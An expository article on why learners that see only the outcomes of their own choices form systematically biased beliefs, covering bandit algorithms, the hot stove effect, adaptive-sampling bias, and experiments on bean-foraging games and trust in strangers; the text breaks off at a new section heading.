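# Systematic biases in agents that learn from the outcomes of their own actions

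## How an agent learns from the results of its own choices

Many agents learn what works by trying it. A doctor learns from the treatments prescribed, a firm from the products it launched, and a computer program from the advertisements it displayed. Such an agent sees the results of the actions it took but not what the other actions would have produced. Its beliefs therefore tend to be wrong in predictable directions, even when it interprets every result correctly. Statisticians, economists, psychologists, organization theorists and machine-learning researchers have studied these errors, mostly under different names.

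Suppose a manager needs one delivery of parts a week and can order from supplier A or supplier B. The manager places one trial order with each. A's lorry arrives on time and B's is late because of a closed road, so from then on the manager orders only from A. In fact, A is on time in 70% of weeks, and B would have been on time in 90%. After a year the manager has had about fifty deliveries from A and knows its reliability well, but has still had only one from B, which was late.

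### The learning loop

The actions open to the agent are its *options*. For each option it holds an *estimate*, its current belief about the option's average outcome. In every round the agent compares its estimates, chooses an option, sees the outcome and revises its estimate of that option for the next round. The outcome is both the agent's earnings for the round and its only new evidence. *Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025), a simulation study of firms that search among many alternatives, describes an organization in this position as one that "earns as it learns".

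Their model has a simple rule for the revision:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (outcome − old estimate)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If w stays constant, recent results count for more than old ones. If w equals 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has now tried the option, the estimate is the plain average of that option's results so far. In both versions, the agent updates only the estimate for the option it chose.

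The agent also needs a rule for choosing. Under the *greedy rule*, it always takes the option with the highest current estimate, as the manager did. The agent then chooses based on its estimates, and its choices determine which estimates it revises. In this process, called *adaptive sampling*, how often the agent tries an option depends on the outcomes that option has already given.

An agent can sample adaptively without dropping any option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when too few of its favourites accept. The firm's sample from the less favoured university is small, and its size depends on what the firm already believes. By contrast, a manager who decided at the outset to order ten times from each supplier, however the deliveries went, would be sampling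 on a fixed plan.

### Partial and full feedback

Under *partial feedback*, also called bandit feedback, the agent sees only the outcome of the option it chose. Under *full feedback*, it also sees what the other options would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives examples of both, as well as an intermediate case. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns only whether the visitor clicked on that headline. An investor who buys one stock can look up how every other stock moved. A shop choosing a price for an app is in between, because a customer who paid ten dollars would presumably have paid five, so a sale at one price is also evidence about lower prices.

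Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, suggest picturing a table of outcomes drawn at random before the agent starts, with one column for each option. Choosing an option uncovers the next cell in its column. With partial feedback, some columns may stay almost entirely covered, and which ones depends on the outcomes that happened to be at the top. Full feedback would uncover a whole row in each round, whatever the agent chose.

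*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows how much this matters with a small example. A safe option always pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The agent tries each option once and then follows the greedy rule. With probability 1/4, the risky option pays nothing when the agent tries it. The agent then estimates its value as 0, compared with 1/2 for the safe option, and never chooses it again.

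If the agent instead sees both payoffs in every round, a bad start still sends it to the safe option, but it keeps seeing results from the risky one. After ten rounds, the chance that the average of those results is below 1/2 has fallen to about 2%, and it keeps falling. The agent's choices no longer affect its evidence, so each estimate is the average of a fair sample whose size doesn't depend on the results, and the greedy rule amounts to ordinary statistics. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that the failure comes from partial feedback, not from data arriving one at a time.

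*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that similar failures still have a substantial probability when the greedy rule starts with many samples of each option instead of one. The rule does better when the outcome of one option gives information about another. For example, if the averages of two options add up to a known total, each result from one also helps estimate the average of the other. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) lists this among the cases in which the greedy rule succeeds.

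### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Under partial feedback, an agent can learn more about an option only by choosing it, which means giving up the reward its favourite option would have given in that round. The usual terms for the two sides of this conflict, exploration and exploitation, come from organization theory. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, contrasted "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties". Exploration includes search, experimentation and innovation, and exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and execution. An organization that only explores bears the losses from its experiments without gaining much of the benefit, while one that only exploits is likely to get stuck in a stable but inferior way of working.

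March's main point was that learning does not produce this balance by itself. The returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, arrive later, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that explored. Feedback therefore rewards exploitation sooner and more clearly. An organization that follows its feedback gets better at what it already does, which helps in the short run but, March argued, can be self-destructive in the long run.

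Bandit theory uses *exploration* more narrowly than March does, and this narrower sense matters for the errors described here. An agent explores in this sense when it chooses an option at least partly to learn from the result, and not only for the expected outcome. March's term describes a kind of activity, whereas this one describes a reason for a choice. A firm that launches an unfamiliar product because its forecasts rank that product first is exploring in March's sense but is greedy in the narrower one. A greedy agent can also switch options without exploring, once enough poor results have lowered its estimate of its favourite below that of the runner-up.

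To measure what an agent loses by not knowing the best option, theorists use *regret*, the total outcome lost by not having chosen the best option from the start:

regret after T rounds = T × (true average of the best option) − (sum of the true averages of the options chosen)

Each week, the manager's chance of an on-time delivery is 20 percentage points lower with A than it would be with B, which over fifty weeks comes to about ten more late deliveries. If the manager never changes supplier, regret grows in proportion to time. A good learning rule makes the regret per round shrink towards zero. An agent can't calculate its own regret, because the formula uses the true averages, which the agent doesn't know. A manager who is used to A's 70% therefore sees no sign that B would be more reliable.

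Regret includes losses from exploring as well as losses from not knowing the best option. In the main simulation in *Cautious Exploitation*, firms had 100 options and 100 periods. Firms that revised their beliefs slowly and chose greedily tried only seven or eight options, and the best one they found was at around the 90th percentile. Firms that learned equally slowly but explored heavily tried about sixty options and found one close to the 99th percentile. Yet the greedy firms earned about 21% less than a firm that had known the best option throughout, while the exploratory firms earned about 44% less because they hardly ever stayed with the good options they had found. This ranking depends on how firms update their beliefs. When Levinthal and Schliesmann had the firms use plain averages and cut the number of options to ten, a moderate amount of exploration did best.

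### Three meanings of "biased"

An estimate is biased if it differs from the true value on average. This depends on what one averages over, so the same agent with the same data may count as too pessimistic, unbiased or too optimistic.

When many agents estimate the fixed true value of the same option by averaging its outcomes, their errors average to zero in expectation if each agent sets its number of trials in advance. Adaptive sampling, in which the number of trials depends on earlier outcomes, introduces a bias. In Denrell's illustration, outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of the final averages are negative. This bias is behind the hot stove effect, the tendency of underestimates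 to outlast overestimates.

The time of measurement must also be fixed. Shin and colleagues consider an agent that stops at its first success. If the option's true success rate is 0.5, the observed rate when the agent stops averages 0.69, so here the error is upward.

One can also average the error over a whole population of options, such as all the suppliers in a region, when the agent knows beforehand how their true values are distributed. This knowledge is called the prior, and an agent that combines it with the data by the rules of probability is Bayesian. Denrell proves that the average error of Bayesian agents over the population is zero, even when early results determine how many more samples they take. This is because an agent that could predict which way it will next revise its estimate should already have revised it.

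The same Bayesian agent is biased about an individual option. Suppose true values centre on 0 with a variance of 1, and a single observation adds noise of the same variance. The correct estimate is then half of what the agent observes. For an unusual option with a true value of 5, the estimate will be 2.5 on average, which is too low. Estimates for options with a true value of -5 will be too high by the same amount on average, so the errors cancel across the population.

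Even when the average error is zero, most agents can end up with beliefs below the population average. Denrell simulated Bayesian agents with the same ten-or-one sampling plan and a noise variance of 5. Of these agents, 57.7% finished with a belief below the population average, although they all knew that only half of the options lie there. Their beliefs were only slightly below the average because they rested on few samples. The minority above the average had taken more samples and held more extreme beliefs, which balanced the others and kept the average error at zero.

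Finally, one can pick the option that looks best after all the estimates are made, and compare its estimate with its true value. In the simplest example, from Shin and colleagues, several options all have a true average of 0, each is observed once, and the highest observation is selected. With ten options and normally distributed outcomes, the selected observation is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. This bias occurs even without adaptive sampling and even with full feedback.

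The bias for a fixed option can obscure the last of these biases. Shin and colleagues object to an earlier paper whose title states that adaptively collected data have a negative bias. That claim is correct under common sampling rules for an option and a time chosen in advance. But an analyst who is reassured by it and adopts the option that looks best may well get less than the estimate for that option.

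### Wrong estimates and wrong choices

A greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest, so an estimate can be badly wrong without leading to a worse choice. Suppose B had actually been on time in 50% of weeks. The manager's estimate of 0% would still be far too low, but A would still be the right supplier.

An agent can also choose badly when its estimates are unbiased. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, a single trial of the risky option gives an estimate that is correct on average, at 3/4, but ranks the options in the wrong order one time in four. An agent that then stays with the safe option has a perfectly accurate estimate of the only option it uses. Fang and Levinthal found that in problems with several stages, even unbiased beliefs can lead to a lower expected payoff if the agent always chooses the option they rate highest than if it relies on them less aggressively.

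Levinthal and Schliesmann distinguish two errors an agent can make when choosing. In an error of commission, the agent persists with an inferior option. In an error of omission, it abandons a good option after bad luck. When Edison searched for a filament, each candidate either gave enough light or did not, so the danger was an error of commission, settling too early on one that was merely adequate. A firm evaluating a product development process risks both errors, because even a good process sometimes produces a failure.

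### Two research traditions

Bandit theory is named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine (*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, 2015). The agent is like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and each option is called an "arm". Slivkins dates the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In 1985 Lai and Robbins showed that regret need not grow faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Bandit theorists call the problem the exploration-exploitation tradeoff and judge a learning rule mainly by its regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) derives the tradeoff directly from partial feedback.

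The organizational research tradition of James March and colleagues starts with firms that repeat what has worked. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) argues that repeating success biases a learner against options that at first appear worse than they are, especially risky and new ones, because adapting to experience restricts the information that later experience can bring. What looks like a timid character or a conservative culture may then be a by-product of learning. Writers in this tradition worry less about regret than about inertia, including competency traps, in which practice with an inferior method keeps a better one unattractive.

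## Why options dropped early are underrated

The manager gave up on supplier B after one late delivery, and so had no way to discover the mistake over the following year. Suppose instead that A's first delivery had been the misleading one, and that A is really on time in only 30% of weeks. The manager would have ordered from A again, and a run of late deliveries would have lowered the estimate within a month or two. An undeserved bad impression lasts longer than an undeserved good one because it leads to fewer of the trials that could correct it.

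Denrell and March called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after a cat in Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897) that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of people returning to restaurants they like and avoiding those where they ate badly. This is usually sensible, but a customer who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back, whereas someone who has one good meal at a bad restaurant returns and discovers the mistake.

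Denrell showed that trying a seemingly poor option less often is enough to make an agent underrate it. Earlier models assumed that the agent stops trying the option altogether.

### A model with two stages

In Denrell's model, an agent first draws k outcomes from an option and averages them. If this first average is above some threshold c, the agent draws h more outcomes; if not, it draws l more. It then averages everything it has seen. Outcomes follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, so an unbiased final average would be 0 in expectation. Its actual expected value is

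bias = − [σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, c = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives the −0.141 mentioned earlier, which can also be calculated without it. Half of the agents start above zero and half below, each by 0.564 on average. After a good start, ten new outcomes join the first two. The new outcomes have an expected value of zero and the first two make up 2/12 of the record, so the error shrinks from 0.564 to 0.094. After a bad start, there is only one new outcome, so the first two make up 2/3 of the record and the error shrinks from −0.564 to −0.376. The mean of 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141.

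The average bias among agents that have turned away from an option is −0.376, much worse than the overall average. If agents dropped the option completely after a bad start (l = 0), those with a bad start would keep their whole error of −0.564, and the overall bias would be −0.235.

Of the agents whose average starts above zero, 37% end with an average below zero, because ten more outcomes can easily outweigh the first two. Only 20% of those that start below zero end above it, so 58.5% of all final averages are too low (Denrell's simulation gave 58.7%). This share is the same at any noise level, but the average error grows in proportion to the noise and is −0.705 when σ = 5.

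### The bias as a covariance

The normal distribution and the single threshold only make the arithmetic easier. Denrell's general theorem covers any distribution of outcomes with a finite mean u, and any rule that sets the number of further draws, n, according to the first average. For a given first average, the expected final average is

(k × first average + n × u) / (k + n)

The first impression therefore has a weight of k/(k + n) in the final estimate. Averaging over all the first impressions the agent might have had gives

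bias = k × Cov(first average, 1/(k + n))

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. If a better start leads to more draws, then 1/(k + n) falls as the first average rises, so the covariance is negative and the final estimate is too low on average. In the worked example, the covariance is −0.0705, and multiplying by k = 2 gives a bias of −0.141. Denrell's printed proof leaves out the factor k, which affects the size of the bias but not its sign.

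The bias changes from negative to positive when a bad start leads to more sampling than a good one. If the agent draws ten more outcomes after a bad start and only one more after a good start, the bias is +0.141. A safety inspector samples this way if she keeps returning to factories that failed their first inspection and rarely visits those that passed. Her repeat visits soon correct the record of a safe factory that failed by bad luck, but she rarely rechecks a dangerous one that passed by good luck, so its rating stays too high. The pessimism of the hot stove effect therefore comes from sampling more of what looks good, not from adaptive sampling in general.

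Giving more weight to recent outcomes doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the agent starts from an unbiased estimate and revises it with a constant weight w, as in the updating rule described earlier. After n further outcomes, its estimate from the end of the first stage still has a weight of (1 − w)^n. With w = 0.2, that weight is 80% after one further outcome and 11% after ten. Denrell proves that the bias equals the covariance between the first-stage estimate and this remaining weight, so the bias is again negative when good first-stage outcomes lead to more trials.

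### Several options over many rounds

In Denrell's model, the agent judges one option against a fixed threshold. In a bandit problem, the agent compares the options with each other and may return to one it has neglected. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that estimates are still biased downward under common choice rules. It begins with a case small enough to write out in full.

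Two options each give 1 or 0. The agent draws once from each and then makes a third draw from the option with the higher result, choosing option 1 if there is a tie. Suppose both options have a true average of 0.5. The four possible pairs of first results are then equally likely:

| First results (option 1, option 2) | Third draw | Expected final average of option 1 | Expected final average of option 2 |
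|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | option 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both estimates are 0.0625 too low on average, but for different reasons. Option 1 gets a second draw unless its first result is 0 and option 2's is 1. In that case, a second draw would have raised option 1's expected average from 0 to 0.25, so its estimate is biased because the agent leaves a bad result uncorrected. Option 2 gets a second draw only in that case, and the agent's correction of its lucky first result lowers its expected average from 1 to 0.75.

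For other true averages μ₁ and μ₂, the two biases are −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ and −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁). The better option can have the larger error. With true averages of 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate for option 1 is too low by 0.036 on average, and the estimate for option 2 by 0.008.

The general theorem of Nie and colleagues has two conditions. The first, *Exploit*, compares two situations that differ only in the past outcomes of one option, which the agent has tried equally often in both. If the agent would choose the option when its average is lower, it must also choose it when its average is higher. The second, *Independence of Irrelevant Options*, requires that when the agent passes over an option, that option's record has no influence on which of the others it picks. An agent that prefers C to D because C is less like A, which had poor outcomes, would violate this condition. With only two options,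 Exploit alone is sufficient.

Under these conditions, the average observed outcome of each option at a time fixed in advance is no higher than the option's true value in expectation. The two are equal only if the number of times the agent tries the option doesn't depend on its outcomes.

The proof fixes the outcomes of all other options, along with any random numbers the agent uses, and considers the way of assigning trials that gives the remaining option the highest expected average while satisfying Exploit. Suppose the number of trials still depended on the outcomes in this best case. Then there would be two histories, identical up to some draw, where a higher result on that draw leads to a different number of trials than a lower one. By Exploit, the higher result can't lead to fewer trials, so it must lead to more. But either the history with the lower result has an average below the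 true value, or the history with the higher result has an average above it, or both. In the first case, extra trials after the lower result would pull its average up. In the second, fewer trials after the higher result would stop its average from being pulled down. Either change would raise the expected average, which was assumed to be as high as possible already. So in the best case the number of trials is constant and the bias is zero, and in every other case the expected average is lower.

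Many standard rules satisfy both conditions. Nie and colleagues check the greedy rule and three others:

- The epsilon-greedy rule is greedy in most rounds but chooses at random in a small fraction of them.
- Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules add a bonus to each average, which is larger for options with few trials, and choose the highest total.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option from the agent's current beliefs and chooses the highest draw.

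Except in epsilon-greedy's random rounds, each rule gives every option a score that rises with that option's own average and does not depend on the other options' records. These kinds of exploration can reduce the bias but do not eliminate it, because the agent still tries an option more often when its results have been good.

Shin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a weaker condition, which they call *optimistic sampling*. In their table of outcomes drawn in advance, raising one outcome of an option must never reduce the number of times the agent has tried that option by a given time. They also give an exact formula for the bias of an option:

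bias = − Cov(final average, number of trials) / expected number of trials

The formula rests on the fact that the expected sum of an option's outcomes equals its true value times the expected number of trials. If a thousand agents in the three-draw example pooled all their results from option 1, the average would therefore be close to 0.5. The bias appears when each agent divides by its own number of trials, because short records are more often bad, and a mean of the agents' averages gives a short record as much weight as a long one.

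Nie and colleagues also simulated how many options an agent underrates at once. They ran the four rules for 100 rounds on five options with normally distributed outcomes, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. With fair samples, an agent would underrate at least three of the five options in half of the runs. In the simulations, this happened in 59% of runs for epsilon-greedy, 66% for the greedy rule, 67% for Thompson sampling and 74% for the UCB rule. An agent is thus likely to underrate most of its options, though its estimate for the current leader can be too high.

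These biases are averages over everything that might have happened to an option. For an option the agent has already dropped, the relevant average covers only the cases in which it was dropped, and the bias can then have the opposite sign. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of a company testing prototypes of an online service. The company stops testing a prototype and declares it promising as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper boundary, and discards any prototype that hasn't crossed the boundary by the end of the test. Over all possible results, a prototype's measured revenue is too high on average, because a test stops early only when the average is high. But the measured revenue of the discarded prototypes is too low on average, so a manager who knows only about the overall bias could wrongly conclude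 that they are even worse than they look.

### What a Bayesian agent believes

A plain average does not account for the number of outcomes behind it. A Bayesian agent gives small samples less weight, but it still shows the hot stove effect. As described earlier, its beliefs are right on average over the whole population of options, yet most such agents end up with estimates below the prior mean.

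The size of this majority depends on the noise. In Denrell's simulations, true values centre on 0 with a variance of 1. When the noise also has a variance of 1, 53.4% of agents finish with a belief below 0. With more noise, the share rises to 57.7%. (Denrell's text gives this second figure for a noise variance of 5, but it fits a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 gives 55.9%.)

The majority arises in the same way as before. With a noise standard deviation of 5, 34% of the agents that start above the prior mean later fall below it, while only 19% of those that start below it rise above it. The Bayesian agents know how they chose their sample sizes and process the outcomes correctly, but those that start below the prior mean still lack the evidence they would need to revise their estimates upward.

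The mean belief stays at zero because the minority of agents with beliefs above zero hold stronger beliefs. At this noise level, an agent with n outcomes multiplies its plain average by n/(n + 25). After a bad start, the agent has three outcomes in total, so an average of −1 gives a belief of only −0.11. After a good start, it has twelve, so an average of +1 gives a belief of +0.32. Across all agents, beliefs above zero are on average about 1.36 times as far from zero as beliefs below zero.

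Denrell uses "underestimate" here to mean a belief below the prior mean, not below the option's true value. In this model, an agent's remaining uncertainty is symmetric around its belief, whatever rule determined the sample size, so exactly half of the options, not most, are better than their agents believe. The distortion appears when someone counts opinions, for example by polling the agents on whether their option is below average.

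Denrell also considers why the two results seem to contradict each other. The plain average is too low for every true value, but the Bayesian estimate has no average bias, even though it approaches the plain average when true values vary enormously. The formula for the two-stage model shows how both results can hold. An option's bias is large only if its true value is close to the threshold, so that luck in the first few draws decides how many more the agent takes. When true values vary much more than the noise, almost no options are that close, and the bias of the plain average disappears too. When true values vary less, the Bayesian agent avoids the average bias by discounting short records, most of which are bad.

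### When the error is large and when it fades

The error grows with the noise in the outcomes and shrinks as the first stage gets longer. In the two-stage example, raising the number of first draws from 2 to 20 reduces the average error from 0.141 to about 0.025. The error also shrinks as the option's true value moves away from the threshold in either direction, because the first few results are then less likely to change whether the option is dropped. If the true value is one standard deviation of the outcomes away from the threshold, the error falls to 0.052, and at two standard deviations it is below 0.003.

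With several options, the other options take the place of the threshold. Nie and colleagues argue that the bias is large when a few good or bad results would substantially change how often the agent tries an option later, which they call "consequential competition". They tested this with three options whose true averages were 2, 1.5 and 1, then doubled and tripled these values to widen the gaps. As the gaps widened, the error of the second-best option grew, while the error of the worst option grew and then shrank. They hypothesize that an option very close to its rival can recover from one bad result, while an option far behind would lose its trials even without one.

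The error fades if the agent keeps returning to the option. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, show that an option's average converges to the truth if the number of trials is certain to grow without limit, but not necessarily if only the expected number does. In their counterexample, an agent tries an option once, drops it forever if the first result is extreme, and otherwise keeps trying it. If 5% of first results count as extreme, the expected number of trials still grows without limit because 95% of agents keep trying the option, but the other 5% keep their extreme estimate permanently.

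A greedy agent can drop an option in a similar way. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with two options whose true averages were 1 and 0.75, the greedy rule had a bias of −0.32 after 16 rounds and still about −0.2 after 1,000. The UCB rule they tested explores enough that its error for the best option quickly approaches zero, but it can underrate the worse options for a long time.

Chen and Lu (2025), in *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, studied UCB rules with two options. They found that how often an option is tried is positively correlated with its own average and negatively correlated with the other option's average. From this they conjectured the size of the bias. For two identical options under UCB1, a standard version of the rule, each estimate would still be too low after 100,000 rounds by about a fifth of its standard error, which is the typical size of the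 random error in an average.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) proves results of this kind for any number of options and a broad family of UCB rules. Under UCB1, the bias relative to the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. The exception is an option that is better than all the others. It eventually gets nearly all the trials whatever its early results were, so its average is almost unbiased.

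The relative bias matters most when several options are tied for best. Suppose an analyst tests whether the true average of one of three tied options is below a certain value, using a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the false-alarm rate is about 6.8% after 1,000 rounds and still about 6.6% after 10,000. A test for deviations in both directions is much less affected, because the extra false alarms on one side offset the missing ones on the other.

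For an option that is clearly worse than the best, the main problem is a lack of data. Suppose an automated system used UCB1 to choose a million times between suppliers that are on time 70% and 90% of the time. By the formulas of Wang and colleagues, it would choose the worse supplier roughly 700 times. Its estimate for that supplier would be about 0.3 percentage points too low on average, but the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so chance would be a larger source of error than the hot stove effect. The manager, by contrast, has a single delivery from B and no plan to order another.

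More exploration reduces the relative bias, but for the UCB rules that Wang and colleagues studied, halving the bias relative to the standard error quadruples regret in the long run if at least one option is worse than the best. Denrell and March had described a similar tradeoff for organizations. An organization that adapts slowly or imprecisely, or remembers its results less reliably, is less likely to reject a good option because of a bad start but more likely to persist with poor options.

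## Evidence from people, firms and online ratings

A risky option, whose outcomes vary, often gives a misleading first impression, which a steady option can't do. If an agent stays away from an option after bad luck for longer than it stays with one after good luck, it should learn to avoid risky options even if it has no dislike of risk. Denrell derived this prediction of the hot stove effect in a model published in 2007.

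### Learned risk aversion

A simple case shows how the avoidance arises. One option always pays 0. A risky option also pays 0 on average, but its outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. The agent revises its estimate of the risky option with a constant weight w, and only after choosing it. It chooses the risky option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−estimate))

This probability is 50% when the estimate is 0, 73% when it is +1 and 27% when it is −1. The agent considers only the estimated average, so it is risk-neutral.

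With an estimate of +1, the agent takes 1.4 rounds on average to try the risky option again. With an estimate of −1, it takes 3.7. Trials produce high and low estimates equally often, but the low ones last longer. Averaging these waiting times over all possible estimates gives the share of rounds in which the agent chooses the risky option in the long run:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(v/2)), where v = wσ² / (2 − w)

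With w = 0.5 and σ = 2, the share is 34%. Doubling σ to 4 reduces it to about 6%. If the agent saw the risky payoff in every round, whatever it chose, high and low estimates would last equally long and the share would be 50%.

Here the agent loses nothing by preferring the safe option, since both options have the same average payoff. Denrell showed that the preference can also arise when the agent follows the best possible learning policy. Suppose half of all risky options are good and half are bad. A good one pays +2 three times out of four and −2 otherwise, while a bad one does the reverse. The agent maximizes its expected total payoff, valuing a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Its best policy is to try the risky option and give up once losses outnumber gains by two. At that point the chance that the option is good is 10%, and further trials would be expected to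 lose more than they gain. Agents that follow this policy eventually abandon every bad option and one good option in nine. About 56% of agents end up with the safe option, although only 50% had a bad risky one.

In some versions of the model, the preference is reversed and agents favor the risky option. This can happen if the risky option usually yields slightly more than the safe one but occasionally causes a large loss, because many agents will not have experienced the loss yet.

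### Rival explanations

People may avoid a variable option for reasons other than missing feedback. They may dislike risk, or focus more on bad results than on good ones. They may also judge options by the few results they remember. Those few usually include no rare outcomes, so people favour whichever option gives the better result most of the time.

Choice-confirmation bias works against the hot stove effect. Palminteri and colleagues found in 2017 that people learning from rewards gave more weight to good news than to bad news about the option they had chosen. For the option they had rejected, they gave more weight to bad news. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a person revises the estimate with a weight of 0.3 after a good result but only 0.1 after a bad one. The estimate settles around the level where upward and downward revisions balance:

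0.3 × ½ × (1 − estimate) = 0.1 × ½ × estimate

This gives an estimate of 0.75 for an option worth 0.5. For a rejected option with the same outcomes and the two weights swapped, the estimate settles around 0.25.

Experimenters can separate the hot stove effect from these explanations by also showing people what the rejected option would have paid.

| Explanation | Prediction with partial feedback | Prediction with full feedback |
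|---|---|---|
| Hot stove effect | People underrate options that started badly | The underrating fades |
| Dislike of risk | People avoid variable options | They still avoid them |
| More attention to bad results | People learn more from bad results | They still do |
| Reliance on small samples | People favour the option that usually pays more | They still favour it |
| Choice-confirmation bias | People overrate the option they choose | They also underrate the one they reject |

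### Good beans and bad beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game to make this comparison. In their first experiment, 88 students had to survive in a world of beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and students learned a bean's value only by eating it. They saw 36 beans three times each and earned five cents for every unit of energy they had left. No simple rule, such as "avoid speckled beans", distinguished good beans from bad ones.

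After the game, the students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. During the game, they had eaten fewer and fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate had stayed about the same. Students who wrongly thought a bean was good discovered their mistake by eating it, but those who wrongly thought a bean was bad avoided it and so didn't find out they were wrong.

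In the second experiment, with 208 students, half saw a bean's value only if they accepted it, and the other half saw the value of every bean. The students who saw only the values of accepted beans again recognized bad beans much better than good ones, but this difference disappeared among those who saw every value. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Greater attention to bad outcomes does not easily explain this result. Students with full feedback had five seconds to study each outcome, so they could have dwelt on the bad ones, but they learned good and bad beans equally well. Choice-confirmation bias does not easily explain it either, because these students should then have discounted good news about beans they had rejected and underrated good beans.

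Fazio and colleagues then changed how willing students were to try beans. Students accepted 73% of the beans when good ones added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, and 63% when good ones added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. The group that accepted more beans still recognized bad beans better than good ones, but by a smaller margin. The margin also shrank when the researchers encouraged risk-taking by describing the game in terms of gains and having students guide a cartoon animal through a maze to food instead of away from a predator.

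In the last experiment, 75 students read a tip, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Students falsely told that these beans were good soon discovered the error, and by the fourth time they met such a bean, they avoided it as often as students who had been correctly warned. Those falsely told that the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them, and many still misjudged them at the end. The false warning lowered accuracy even after the researchers controlled for how often students had eaten the beans, so avoidance wasn't the only reason for the errors. In an earlier version with a milder tip, the pattern appeared only among the roughly half of students who had acted on the tip.

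In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same task. With full feedback, the network made no errors. When it learned only from beans it had rated highly enough to "eat", it recognized nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no built-in aversion to risk or special sensitivity to losses, so partial feedback alone was enough to produce the asymmetry.

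Even students who had received full feedback tended to call an unfamiliar bean bad if it lay midway between known good and known bad ones, so partial feedback doesn't explain this tendency. The network did not do this once the researchers had allowed for its errors about familiar beans. People therefore seem to have a separate negative bias when they judge new things by their resemblance to old ones.

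### Trust in strangers

People usually find out whether a stranger deserved their trust only if they gave it, so mistaken distrust can go uncorrected. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning had participants watch short videos of people and decide whether to trust each one in a game with money. Some participants received feedback about everyone, some only about those they trusted, and some about no one.

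PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment with 120 participants and 56 videos. For each video, participants could keep €7.50 or hand it over in the hope of receiving half of a €30 pot. They expected 52% of the people in the videos to share the money, but 80% did. Participants who received feedback about everyone raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. They became less cynical than those who received feedback only after trusting and those who received none.

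The participants were already cynical when they arrived, so the experiment shows that partial feedback sustains cynicism, but not that it caused it. Psychologie Aktuell reports another possible cause, that people underestimate strangers to avoid harmful mistakes. Such caution could explain the low starting estimate, but not why feedback about everyone raised it so much. The remaining gap between 71% and 80% could reflect slow learning, or a tendency to discount good news about people one has decided not to trust.

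Feedback after trusting should have corrected more of the error than it did, because most of the people in the videos were trustworthy and participants who trusted someone should usually have had a good result. Participants may have chosen people who looked reliable and credited the good results to their own judgment of character, which would have left their opinion of everyone else unchanged.

Low expectations also reduce trust less than the hot stove model assumes. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two earlier studies in which participants could keep $5 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $20 and could return $10. Participants estimated a 45% chance of getting money back in one study and 59% in the other, but 79% and 90% of partners returned it. When the same bet was a lottery, participants required at least a 62% chance of winning in the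 first study and 75% in the second. By that standard, only 30% of them should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm, since refusing to trust people can seem to insult their character. If people also follow this norm outside the laboratory, they have more opportunities than a greedy agent to discover that they underestimate others, so their persistent cynicism probably has other causes too.

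### Four hundred presses of a button

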